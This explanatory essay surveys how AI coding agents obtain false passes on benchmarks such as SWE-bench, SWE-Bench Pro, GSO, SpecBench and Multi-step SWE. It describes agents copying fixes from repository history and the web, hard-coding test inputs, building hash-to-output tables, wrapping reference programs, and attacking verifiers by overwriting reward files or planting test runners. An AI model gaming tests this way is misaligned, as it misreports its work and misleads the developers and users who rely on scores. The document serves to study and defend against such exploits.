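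A model that copies an answer could often have worked it out itself, so the share of copied passes overstates how much copying inflates a score. But a score taken with open access doesn't show which passes the model could have achieved without copying. Scores taken with restricted access may also be too high, because Jain's harness still allowed package registries, one of the places where Poolside's agents had looked, and could not stop a model from remembering a fix.

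Luo and colleagues, who work at Scale AI, one of the companies behind SWE-Bench Pro, compared successive models from each developer on the tasks that all of that developer's compared models had passed. The share of these tasks with confirmed cheating rose from 24% for Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5, and from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1 and to zero for GPT-6 Astra, mainly because these models took far fewer fixes from the repository history. Luo and colleagues do not credit better training for the drop, because access to history and the network differed between the runs and they had not corrected for it.

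### Closing the network while the agent works

Blocking the network completely can prevent legitimate work, because some tasks need downloads and looking things up is part of a programmer's job. Adams and colleagues mention an agent that was writing a program to reproduce an image and found a well-known small renderer on its author's website. The renderer had inspired the task but did not solve it, and a good engineer might also have looked it up. Jain accepts that some evaluations should allow broad access, provided the score is meant to reflect that access.

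Poolside also added a sentence to the prompt forbidding the use of online solutions and copying from other parts of the project's record. This measurably reduced cheating by a model that was especially prone to it, but did not eliminate it.

Dan and colleagues turn network access on and off by phase in SWE-Bench Pro V2, their October 2026 revision. The container has open access during set-up and during grading, when 32 tasks have to download something. While the agent works, the container can reach only the server that runs the model. When they left the network open for comparison, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs, and in 25 of those it downloaded the project it was supposed to fix. They also regrade each patch in a clean container.

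None of this removes what a model has memorised. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could all recite details of gold patches or task descriptions. GPT-5.2 wrote out the exact fix for one task after receiving part of its description. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases for SWE-Bench Pro, and no model produced a complete gold patch word for word.

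### Hidden tests that accept wrong patches

A model that never looks up the answer can still get a false pass if the tests are too weak, as GenProg did when it deleted features that hardly any test used. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often this is possible in benchmarks and training data for coding models. The audit first appeared in June 2026, and a November version adds newer benchmarks.

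Its first target was a set of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified:

1. A language model sees the issue, the opening 30 lines of the gold patch and the fail-to-pass tests. It then writes at most three patches meant to pass these tests while leaving the issue unsolved.
2. The benchmark's own harness runs the patches.
3. A filter compares every passing patch with the gold patch, ignoring spaces and comments. If they match, the supposed exploit is simply the right answer.
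4. For the rest, another model writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. The script runs with the gold patch and with the suspect patch, and a task counts as hackable if any result differs.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 14 tasks had a passing patch. On three of them, every passing patch was identical to the gold patch, which left 11 hackable tasks, or 22.4% of those audited. The first version of the audit did not filter out gold patches and reported 28.6%.

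The filter mattered much more when the attacker could not see any of the gold patch. Without the excerpt in its prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced 91 passing "exploits" in three runs, and 28 of them (31%) were the gold patch, compared with 6 of 141 with the excerpt. The attacker sometimes labelled these patches as real fixes, in one case as a "minimal true fix". Many of these bugs need only a line or two, so the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the correct one, even when the attacker was asked to cheat. Rajan adds that the model may also have remembered the fixes.

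The results depend heavily on the attacker and on the benchmark:

| Benchmark | Attacker | Tasks attacked | Hackable |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Sonnet 4 | 49 | 22% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Sonnet 5.5 | 49 | 58% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Sonnet 5.5, without the gold patch | 49 | 32% |
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | Sonnet 5.5 | 100 | 23% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Sonnet 5.5 | 112 | 8% (9 tasks) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Sonnet 5.5 | 62 | 3% (2 tasks) |

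The Verified rows count any difference from the gold patch, and some of those differences are harmless. Counting only inputs that the issue mentions lowers the 58% to 22%. The last three rows are stricter and count an exploit only if it fails an additional test that the gold patch passes. They are also lower bounds, because the attacker had one attempt per task without seeing the tests and one after reading them. In SWE-bench Pro V2, another 35 tasks had passing patches that Rajan could not classify.

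Most of the exploits special-case the tests. One SWE-bench Pro V2 task requires code that rewrites search queries, and the exploit is a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another requires a security option that rejects untrusted arguments, and the exploit rejects only the two arguments used in the tests. On a SWE-bench Verified task, the exploit checks which function called it and behaves correctly only if the caller is one of two particular tests.

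The differences between benchmarks probably depend partly on who wrote the tests. According to *TestJack* (2026), DeepSWE's developers wrote its tasks from scratch, with tests meant for grading. SWE-bench Pro V2 uses tests that a project's developers wrote for their own change. Only an attacker that had read the verifier could exploit Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks. One of the two exploits switched off Lean's kernel check, much like the false proof reported in *BenchShield*.

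### Wrong patches in real submissions and training data

An attack shows which wrong patches the tests would accept, but models that try to solve a task may rarely write them. Rajan therefore also examined 1,344 passing patches from five top models on DeepSWE's public leaderboard. Reviews by several language models confirmed that 12 of these (0.9%) were wrong.

*TestJack* audits passing runs one by one and reports a very different figure. It generates tests for requirements that a patch might violate and keeps those that the reference solution passes. Using these tests, it rejected 34.4% of 4,487 passing runs on five benchmarks, and 43.5% of those on DeepSWE.

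The gap between the two audits may come less from the code than from how each defines a wrong patch. In Rajan's sample, 542 of the 1,344 patches (40%) gave a different answer from the reference on some requirement in the instructions, which is close to TestJack's rate. Two reviewing models then both labelled 47 of these wrong, and a stricter review kept 12. Rajan's low figure therefore depends on language models having judged most differences harmless or unclear, and no person checked them. TestJack's high figure could include correct solutions that differ from the reference in ways that don't matter. The audits also covered different runs, so the comparison is rough.

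False passes do more harm in training data because a model learns from them. The developers of SWE-agent-LM-32B trained it on 5,016 records of successful repairs, accepting each repair because it passed the tests. Rajan compared 873 of these patches with the gold patch. On a case described in the issue, 169 (19.4%) produced a different result from the gold patch, and a reviewing model classified 60 (6.9%) as wrong. One of these removed a security check from a login service. Another detected the random numbers used in the tests and returned answers from a prepared table.

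In 15 of the harmless cases, the model's patch followed the issue more closely than the gold patch did. A filter that treats every difference from the gold patch as an error would have thrown these cases out.

### Why most of the new tests failed on the gold patch

The obvious way to strengthen a weak test suite is to add tests. Rajan had Sonnet 4 write tests that should fail on the known exploits, and first ran each one on the gold patch. Of the 111 tests, 65 failed on the gold patch, 40 passed and 6 gave no clear result, so 61.9% of the 105 tests with clear results failed.

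The gold patch is supposed to be correct, so a test that rejects it will probably reject most other correct patches too. Adding the test would stop incorrect patches from passing but cause correct ones to fail.

Rajan examined six tests that had failed in this way, and each contained an ordinary mistake about the project's code, not about the exploit it was meant to catch. One referred to a class by the wrong name. Another passed the same argument twice, which Python does not allow. A third expected Django's escape function, which turns special characters into HTML codes, to do the reverse.

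A language model had approved all six. Across four versions of the repair process, Rajan could check 61 of its approvals by running the test on both the gold patch and the exploit, and 30 were wrong. In the version that did not try the tests on the gold patch first, the model reported that 7 of 8 hackable tasks were repaired, but only one was.

Running both programs is a safeguard that takes little compute, and it can help language models write useful tests. By November 2026, Rajan had found 324 wrong patches in the SWE-agent-LM data. For 290 of them, Rajan had a test that the gold patch passes and the wrong patch fails.

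### What GSO's correctness tests caught and missed

GSO (General Software Optimization) tests whether models can make real projects faster. A patch must pass correctness tests and reach at least 95% of a human expert's speedup. In November 2025, Shetty and Jain (2025) had GPT-5 judge several times whether each patch was a reward hack and took the majority verdict.

On average, 30% of a model's attempts were hacks. Hacks that passed the correctness tests made up 18% of all attempts, so the tests missed three out of five hacks. For o3, undetected hacks made up 30% of attempts.

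In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to speed up the selection of rows from a table. A much faster method works if the requested row numbers are consecutive, but Sonnet's code checked only the first, middle and last numbers before using it. For the request [0, 1, 2, 7, 4], these are 0, 2 and 4, just as in a consecutive list, so the code returned row 3 instead of row 7. The tests were unlikely to catch this error because they used consecutive, reversed and random row numbers, and random numbers almost never fit this pattern.

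The speed requirement removed many of the remaining hacks, because crude tricks seldom matched the expert's speed. GPT-5's verdicts can be wrong, though the researchers adjusted its instructions after checking hundreds of flagged patches by hand.

### Hidden tests that reject correct patches

A hidden test can also be wrong in the opposite direction. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them, or 82 problems:

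- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One task asks for a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code, and its tests import a function named get_annotation. The issue never mentions that name. A correct patch that calls the function anything else fails before a single test has run.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description did not ask for. One pull request for the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues in the same function. The task describes one of them, and the tests cover all three.
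- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI had picked problems that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If none of the other 362 problems had such a flaw, the overall rate would be 16%, and a programmer who solved every sound problem and no flawed one would score 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so flawed problems may have made up most of the apparent room for improvement, even though three experts had reviewed every problem before its release.

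OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead and withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 of the 731 tasks broken (27.4%), and a separate review with five engineers per task found 249 (34.1%). Of the four types of fault, low test coverage produces false passes, while overly strict tests, incomplete descriptions and misleading descriptions mostly produce false fails. An independent audit, mentioned in the online discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable.

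These numbers are hard to reconcile with the models' scores. Excluding tasks whose main fault was low coverage (4.1% of the benchmark in one review, 9.4% in the other), about a quarter of the tasks had faults that should have made them reject ordinary correct solutions. An honest programmer would then score about 75%, but OpenAI notes that frontier models had reached 80.3%, and Opus 4.8 Max scored 87.1% in Cursor's open harness. With the history and most of the network closed, it scored 73.0%. That this is close to 75% may be partly luck, since a broken task does not reject every correct patch. Still, scores well above 75% suggest that models were getting the tests' unstated requirements from outside the task description.

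### Repairing the instructions

Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks for SWE-Bench Pro V2. That is far more than 30%, partly because 223 of the repairs changed only files used in grading. In 141 tasks, the tests required something the instructions did not state. For example, one task was to list the applications on a Mac. When an application's name could not be read, models used its folder name, "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample".

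Their rule was to correct the instructions and never to change a test to match them. After each correction, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch wrote a solution from the new text, and they kept the correction only if that solution passed. They discarded tasks whose tests depended on incidental details of the gold patch, because describing those details would have given the solution away.

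The repairs confirm that many failures had been false. The researchers examined 27 tasks with corrected instructions, 18 of which no model they tried had solved before. All the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the new version.

But Rajan found 23 hackable tasks among 100 from this version. The two results are compatible because the repair mainly addressed false fails. The engineers removed 33 tasks with insufficient tests and added an assertion to another, but wrote no new tests. They confirmed that every gold patch passes and that an empty patch fails every task. Neither check catches a table of 16 memorised queries.

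### How a false fail rewards guessing

A test that rejects correct work lowers scores unevenly, because some producers still pass by knowing or guessing what it checks for.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that looked almost impossible. In one, the tests require a new parameter, edit_only, which the description does not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had introduced it around version 4.1 and noted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. An equally good programmer who had never seen Django's release notes would have failed.

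In training, such tests reward the wrong skill. Suppose a model writes 16 correct patches for the pylint task, but only one happens to name its function get_annotation, as the hidden tests require. Group scoring like that used in *Kevin* for GPU kernels strongly reinforces this patch and makes the other 15 less likely, so the model learns to prefer the name. Over many flawed tasks, such training favours memorising details of public projects and guessing what a test author probably wrote.

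The Qwen Team tried to remove tasks of this sort before training, using a model to judge whether the instructions and tests agree. Bad tasks were much more common among those its models never solved than among those they usually solved. Training on the filtered set improved results on SWE-Bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench, and left results on SWE-bench Verified about the same.

Hidden tests that reject correct fixes also make leaked answers more valuable. The published fix and its tests contain the exact names and messages that the instructions leave out, so an agent that looks them up can pass tests that honest work can't. Jain describes an agent that obtained the hidden test files and wrote the expected error message directly into its code.

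## Compilers and other large programs written by AI agents

A reviewer can read a typical SWE-bench fix in a few minutes. AI agents now also write programs of 100,000 lines or more, which hardly anybody will read, so their users depend almost entirely on tests. The best-known example is a C compiler that a team of agents wrote in early 2026 for Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher and one of the developers of ImpossibleBench. Carlini used GCC as the reference to locate the compiler's faults.

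### Sixteen agents and one kernel

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler in parallel over two weeks, without internet access. Each agent had its own copy of the code and merged its changes into a shared version. Carlini did not assign the tasks. Before starting one, an agent created a small file to claim it so that no other agent would pick it. In nearly 2,000 sessions costing just under $20,000, the agents wrote about 100,000 lines of Rust. The compiler could build a bootable Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors.

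Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests and the agents' working environment, because unsupervised agents will solve the wrong problem if the verifier rewards it. Existing compiler test suites were enough at first, since they contain hundreds of independent tests and each agent could work on a different failure. The agents could not divide up the Linux kernel this way because it is one large program. They all ran into the same fault, fixed it, and overwrote each other's changes.

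### Finding the faulty file

Carlini's solution was to build one kernel with two compilers:

1. The harness picks a random minority of the kernel's files for the new compiler and compiles the rest with GCC.
2. It combines the compiled files into a kernel and runs it.
3. If the kernel works, the fault that the agents are looking for is not in the new compiler's share.
4. If the kernel fails, the harness recompiles some of that share with GCC and tries again, until only the faulty files are left.

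Unlike in ordinary differential testing, GCC supplies parts that the tester assumes to be sound, and the test is whether the whole kernel works.

Suppose the kernel had only eight files, and the new compiler mistranslated files 3 and 6, each badly enough to crash the kernel. If the new compiler builds all eight, the kernel crashes in whichever faulty file runs first, and every agent sees the same crash. With random subsets, one agent might start with files 2, 6 and 7:

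| Build | New compiler | GCC | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 6, 7 | 1, 3, 4, 5, 8 | fails |
| 2 | 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 | fails |
| 3 | 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 | works |

The kernel started working once GCC compiled file 6 in place of the agents' compiler, so the fault is in how the agents' compiler handles that file. A second agent, working at the same time, will start by using the agents' compiler on files 1, 3 and 5 and find a fault in file 3. A third will start with files 4 and 8, see a working kernel, and pick another set of files to test.

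The method works well on large programs. harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026), an independent test of the compiler, counted 2,844 C files in a standard x86 kernel. If an agent starts with 300 of them and one is faulty, the agent can find that file in at most nine more builds by halving the set each time.

### Faults that need two files

Once the new compiler could handle every file in this way, some pairs of files still failed when it compiled both, although either file worked when GCC compiled the other. Carlini does not describe the causes, but running out of stack, a program's temporary working memory, would have this effect. Suppose a function in file 3 calls one in file 6, and they share 16 KB of stack. Each needs 1 KB if GCC compiles it and 9 KB if the new compiler does. The kernel works if the new compiler compiles only one of the files, because the functions need 10 KB in total, but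 it crashes if the new compiler compiles both, because they need 18 KB.

Random subsets seldom reveal such a pair. If the new compiler gets 10% of the files, it gets both files of a given pair in only about one build in a hundred. Simple halving also fails, because files 1 to 4 work and so do files 5 to 8. A search for a single faulty file would test the first half, find no failure, and wrongly rule out file 3.

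Carlini therefore added delta debugging, a technique that Zeller (1999), in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?*, introduced for finding the smallest set of changes that makes a program fail. Zeller's prototype traced a failure in the debugger GDB to a single change among 178,000 changed lines within a few hours. When neither half fails alone, the search leaves one half with the new compiler while it narrows down the other, and then swaps them:

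| Build | New compiler | Kernel | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 8 | fails | There is a fault |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | works | |
| 3 | 5 to 8 | works | The fault needs files from both halves |
| 4 | 1 to 4, with 5 and 6 | fails | One of them is 5 or 6 |
| 5 | 1 to 4, with 5 | works | It is 6 |
| 6 | 5 to 8, with 1 and 2 | works | The other is 3 or 4 |
| 7 | 5 to 8, with 3 | fails | It is 3 |

Eight files form only 28 pairs, so a tester could try each one. A kernel of 2,844 files has about four million pairs, but this search can find a single faulty pair in at most about 25 builds.

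### How reliable the kernel test was

The agents could not change what counted as a working kernel, because Linux's developers had written the source code and there was no file of expected answers to overwrite. Carlini does not mention any lock on the test scripts, so an agent might have been able to edit them, but anybody can repeat the test with a clean copy of Linux.

The independent tester at harshanu.space tried to build the kernel with the new compiler three days after Carlini's announcement. The compiler accepted all 2,844 C files without an error, but the linker, which joins the compiled files into one program, reported about 40,000 undefined references and produced no kernel. This need not contradict Carlini, who had made his demonstration video with GCC's assembler and linker and warned that the new compiler's own versions were still somewhat buggy.

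Random subsets make it pointless for a compiler to special-case any particular combination of files. Because the kernel's source is public, a compiler could still recognise each file, substitute a stored copy of GCC's translation, and pass with every combination. Nothing suggests that the agents' compiler did this, and it also compiled other programs, which such a table would not have helped with.

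GCC was a good choice of reference because Linux's developers have built their kernel with it for decades. If a kernel compiled partly with GCC and partly with the new compiler failed, the new compiler was almost certainly at fault. A working kernel is weaker evidence that the new compiler is correct, because starting a kernel runs only part of its code. A mistranslated driver for a device that the test machine lacks would go unnoticed.

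### The reference as a means of passing

An x86 processor starts in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux allows at most 32 KB of code for this phase. The new compiler's code exceeded 60 KB, and Carlini tried hard to get Opus to fix this, without success. The finished compiler therefore calls GCC for this phase. Carlini had asked for a compiler without dependencies, and he disclosed the exception, writing that Claude "simply cheats here". According to him, the ARM and RISC-V versions do not need GCC for this.

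The kernel test cannot detect whether the agents' compiler used GCC to produce the start-up code, because the kernel starts correctly either way. The harness needed GCC for most of the files, so GCC was always available to the agents' compiler. A tester could prevent such use by running the agents' compiler in a container without GCC and assembling the mixed kernel elsewhere.

Some tasks require the agent to use the reference. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a compiled program and its documentation and asks them to write a new program that behaves the same way. Its 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the video software FFmpeg. Agents may run the original as often as they like, because only the original shows the required behaviour in full. Hidden tests then check whether the new program behaves like the original.

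In early trials, agents occasionally submitted a thin wrapper that passed every input on to the original program. More hidden tests would not have exposed these wrappers, because their outputs came from the original. Before grading a submission, the researchers now delete every file whose hash, a fingerprint computed from its contents, matches the original's. An altered copy would have a different hash and escape deletion, but the agents can't copy the original because they have permission to run it but not to read it.

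The researchers also cut off internet access. When they left it on in an experiment, a panel of nine AI judges flagged cheating on 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT-5 mini. Most of the flagged agents had looked up the source code. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the tasks for the three stronger models, partly over whether reading the source of a library the program uses counts as cheating.

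A single undetected wrapper would have badly distorted the results, because none of the nine models in the main evaluation passed every test on any task with the protections in place. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. The task instructions also forbid wrappers, and *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) used the same wording in October.

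### A 99% pass rate and its limits

Carlini reports that his agents' compiler passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including the "torture tests" from GCC's own suite. It could build FFmpeg, the database SQLite and the game Doom. But it failed on some other projects, and the code it produced ran slower than code from GCC with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Towards the end of the project, new features and fixes often broke existing features.

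Lattner (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reviewed the source code. Chris Lattner started LLVM, and he calls the compiler real progress and a competent textbook implementation. But he also found design choices that "suggest optimization toward passing tests rather than building general abstractions". Lattner gives three examples:

- The optimiser works by rereading the assembly text that the compiler has already produced. Compilers normally optimise an internal representation of the program.
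- The parser, which reads the source code, recovers poorly from errors and gets some unusual cases wrong.
- The compiler apparently does not read the system's header files, which declare standard functions and types. Instead, it contains the definitions that its tests need.

Lattner considers the third the most serious and expects the compiler to generalise poorly beyond its tests. An early bug report supports him only in part. On fresh installations of two Linux distributions, the compiler could not build the "hello world" example in its own instructions because it did not find two standard headers. The error messages pointed to lines inside another system header, so the compiler must have read at least that one.

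Optimisation is easy to neglect when tests check only a program's output. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) found code in the compiler for one common optimisation, which avoids computing the same expression twice, but the compiler did not perform it in a few trial programs. The tester at harshanu.space found that the compiler's optimisation setting had no effect, and that the optimised and unoptimised versions of SQLite were byte-for-byte identical.

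SQLite built with the new compiler gave correct answers but took 2 hours and 6 minutes to run a benchmark that GCC's unoptimised version finished in 10.3 seconds. A single query accounted for about 98% of that time, taking 7,432 seconds compared with 0.047 for GCC's version. The tester attributes this to inefficient code that runs about a billion times, but GCC's version could not have run a billion steps in 0.047 seconds, since that would be over 20 billion per second. The two versions probably followed different procedures. The new compiler may have mistranslated the part of SQLite that chooses a fast method, causing SQLite to fall back on a slow one. Comparing outputs would not reveal such a fault, because both methods give the same answer.

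Random programs provide a better test of Lattner's prediction. According to a report on the project's website, the compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen, a newer generator. Regehr (2026), whose research group developed both generators, then tested the compiler further with YARPGen. Whenever a program exposed a fault, he cut it down to a few lines and had OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex repair the compiler. One fault could turn the negative of the unsigned number 8 into −8, where C requires 4,294,967,288.

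After 11 repairs, Regehr found no errors in about 200,000 YARPGen programs or in a similar number from Csmith. The Csmith result is more informative because he had used only YARPGen to find the faults. It means, with 95% confidence, that the repaired compiler mistranslates fewer than about 15 in a million Csmith programs. Regehr concludes that the compiler had not been irrevocably specialised for its original tests. This answers part of Lattner's criticism, but the generators cover only a subset of C and do not test whether the compiler rejects illegal code.

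### Visible tests for single features, hidden tests for combinations

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) studies the difference between passing the available tests and building a working program. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference implementation) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). For each task, the agent receives a written specification and visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time. For a database, separate tests check that it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. The hidden tests combine these features, for example in one query that does all three.

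The researchers defined the "reward hacking gap" as the share of visible tests that a program passes minus the share of hidden tests that it passes. They evaluated Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax.

Nearly all the agents scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between the two scores grew with the length of the program. The largest gap was 21 percentage points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000 lines. The 90th percentile of the gap across runs rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length. However, length explains only about a fifth of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.21).

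Zhao and colleagues suggest that longer programs have more connections between their parts, and that these multiply faster than the features do. Ten features need only ten single tests but form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. The visible tests also became thinner as the programs grew:

| Length of reference implementation | Tasks | Average lines | Average visible tests | Lines per visible test |
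|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 96 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 209 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 844 |

The growing gap may therefore partly reflect how few tests the agents had for the longer programs.

Long programs do not always fail in this way. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, agents also rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code. The best rebuilt versions of gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, and Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours to rebuild it. Epoch AI cautions that the original code was probably in the models' training data, though the models also succeeded on several programs they showed no sign of having memorised.

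In SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on the visible and hidden tests. Weaker models did almost as well as stronger ones on the visible tests but much worse on the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues measured strength by the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which is a crude measure of programming ability. The strongest models still had a gap, which for Claude Code was 43 to 48 points, depending on how the system chose which version of a program to improve next.

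### A table of answers and features that work only alone

The most extreme case was a C compiler that Codex wrote. The agent compiled the visible test programs with GCC, ran them and recorded their output. It then wrote a 2,900-line table mapping each program's hash to its output. The "compiler" hashes whatever program it receives, looks up the output and produces code that prints it. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. It never called GCC when it ran, so removing GCC before grading would not have stopped it.

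Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests, so it discarded the real compiler in favor of the table.

A much more common problem was a program whose features worked only in isolation. One agent's database had separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and each part passed its own tests. But the grouping code could not find columns that came from a joined table, because the parts shared no record of which columns existed. The database passed all the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones.

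Both programs received false passes, but only the compiler's came from deliberate exploitation. To build the table, the agent had to collect the test answers and write code that recognises each test. A real compiler needs neither, and the result cannot compile even the simplest new program. The database contains no code written for particular tests, and it should handle a new query that uses only one feature. Its design was too simple for the specification, a mistake that an honest programmer could also make if the tests never combined features.

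The name "reward hacking gap" is misleading because the gap includes deliberate exploits, poor designs and unintended failures on hard combinations of features. The researchers had to inspect the programs to tell these apart, and they found few deliberate exploits. Testers need to know the difference because each problem calls for different tests. A table of answers fails on any new input, even one that tests a single feature, but only tests that combine features expose the faulty database.

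Showing the agents tests of combinations sometimes helped. On the database task, it reduced the gap from 35 to 9 points, although each of that task's only 11 hidden tests counts for 9 points. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly changed. As with GenProg, better tests help only if the producer can write a correct program.

### Carlini's compiler and illegal programs

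Zhao and colleagues also ran Carlini's compiler on their C task. It passed 97.8% of the 46 visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. The agents they had given the same task had a median gap of 55 points.

Nearly all of the gap came from 61 hidden tests of illegal programs, which a compiler should reject. Carlini's compiler accepted a call with three arguments to a function that takes two, and a break statement outside any loop. It passed more than 97% of the tests of legal programs that combine features. If that rate applies to all 238 legal programs, it must have failed about 43 of the 61 illegal ones.

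The score of 83.3% overstates how well the compiler does on unfamiliar tests. Of the 299 hidden tests, 150 come from GCC's torture suite, which Carlini's agents had used during development. If the compiler passed all of those, it passed about 99 of the other 149, or two thirds.

In Carlini's account, the agents that wrote the compiler chose their own tasks and worked without active human intervention. This does not fit Zhao and colleagues' description of the compiler as the product of "continuous human supervision", from which they conclude that reward hacking also occurs under careful human guidance. Their result is better evidence about the torture suite, which they say checks that a compiler translates correct programs correctly but never that it rejects incorrect ones.

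Shape of Code independently found the same weakness and offers another explanation. Models learn mostly from source code that compiles, so their training data contains few examples of the errors a compiler must report. Both explanations could be true, and tests with illegal programs would help in either case. The Ada validation suite already contained such programs in 1986. For C, Shape of Code points to a freely available collection covering the 80 sections of the standard that list what a compiler must reject.

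## Verifiers designed to distrust the code they run

*Multi-step SWE*, a benchmark for coding agents that the company Klavis AI published in November 2026, also includes tests with programs that a correct implementation must reject. Each of its 69 tasks is a sequence of 5 to 15 large steps on one codebase. In one task, the agent writes a Lua interpreter and then upgrades it to four later versions of the language. The best of nine models, Claude Opus 5.5, completed every step of a task in 18.5% of its attempts. The verifier has to build and run the agent's code to grade each step, and the benchmark's developers assumed that this code might be hostile.

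### Four kinds of shortcut

The developers set out to block tampering with the grader, memorising expected outputs, delegating the work to existing software, and passing the checks without doing the work.

These verifiers mostly rely on separate environments and permissions to prevent tampering. After each step, the harness copies the agent's files into another container, where the verifier recompiles the program from source and ignores any executable the agent left behind. The submitted code runs under a user account with few rights, so the operating system blocks it from writing the reward file or reading the expected outputs. The verifier also ends the agent's processes before it computes the reward, so they can't change the verdict.

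In 18 tasks, the agent must speed up a library whose optimised routines the developers have removed. A step earns its reward only if the outputs are right and the speedup exceeds that of the developers' solution. The unoptimised library's running time matters as much as its outputs, because an agent that could slow the library down would appear faster. The verifier builds its own copy of that library and its own timer. It also confirms that the function it times is the one the library calls. Otherwise, an agent could have the timer measure a fast function while the library kept using the slow one.

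A submission might also avoid failing by preventing tests from running, since a check that every test passed succeeds if none ran. Each group of tests therefore declares how many cases it contains, and the step scores zero if fewer cases run, if the build fails, or if grading takes too long.

To stop memorisation, the speed tasks generate their inputs at grading time and use different inputs for the correctness check and the timing. The altered versions of public tests, such as Ethereum transactions with changed balances, serve the same purpose.

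Delegation produces correct outputs, so the verifier has to look for it separately. In 56 tasks, the agent's only network access is to its own model. The verifier scans the agent's files for foreign executables and watches whether the graded program hands work to another process. For the PHP and Ruby interpreters, it compares the structure of the agent's source code with that of the official source, which exposes a copy even if the agent has renamed everything. A model could still rewrite a public routine from memory. The developers checked for this in one library, simdutf, over 252 steps. A median of 9% of the lines that agents added appeared word for word somewhere in the original library, and 0.2% in the corresponding file. This suggests that the agents wrote most of the code themselves, but the comparison would miss a reworded copy.

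The remaining measures deal with coverage. A Lua test program typically contains many assertions, statements that stop the program if a condition is false, and it passes if it runs to the end. An interpreter that ignored failed assertions would pass every such test, so the verifier includes programs that must stop with an error. In a task on web-page layout, "block" is the right display type for most elements, so a program that always answers "block" would usually be right. The verifier therefore gives credit for an element only if all its layout values are correct. It also tests each step's new requirements with cases that the previous step's code fails, so an agent earns nothing by leaving its code unchanged.

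None of this helps if the reference is wrong. To reduce that risk, the developers based instructions and tests on the same existing material wherever they could, such as a language manual and its official test suite. They also had experienced engineers review every task twice.

### Attacks by the benchmark's own developers

The developers then attacked their own verifiers. After each successful attack they added a check, and tested it both on the attack and on their reference solutions. They give six examples:

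| Task | Attack | Result | Check that now stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| File server | A background process overwrites the reward | Step passed | The score passes through a channel the agent can't write to |
| Java project | A planted class replaces the test runner and reports success | Step passed | Java loads the verifier's own test runner first |
| Go tools | The program reads the expected outputs from disk | 62 of 133 cases passed | Only the administrator account can read them |
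| Protocol Buffers compiler | The program unpacks and runs the official compiler | Step passed | The scan includes compressed files |
| Rails website | A setting hides warnings about outdated functions | That check passed | The verifier records warnings inside the running program |
| BoringSSL (cryptography) | A function returns stored results for repeated inputs | 194-fold speedup (reference solution: 38-fold) | The input changes slightly on every timed call |

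None of these attacks altered an expected output, so write-protecting the reference would not have stopped any of them.

Retesting with a reference solution catches a new check that rejects every program, but it can miss a check that wrongly rejects other correct programs. The developers could only block attacks they had thought of. In the other 13 tasks, which involve upgrading old projects to newer software, agents have open network access and could look for existing solutions.

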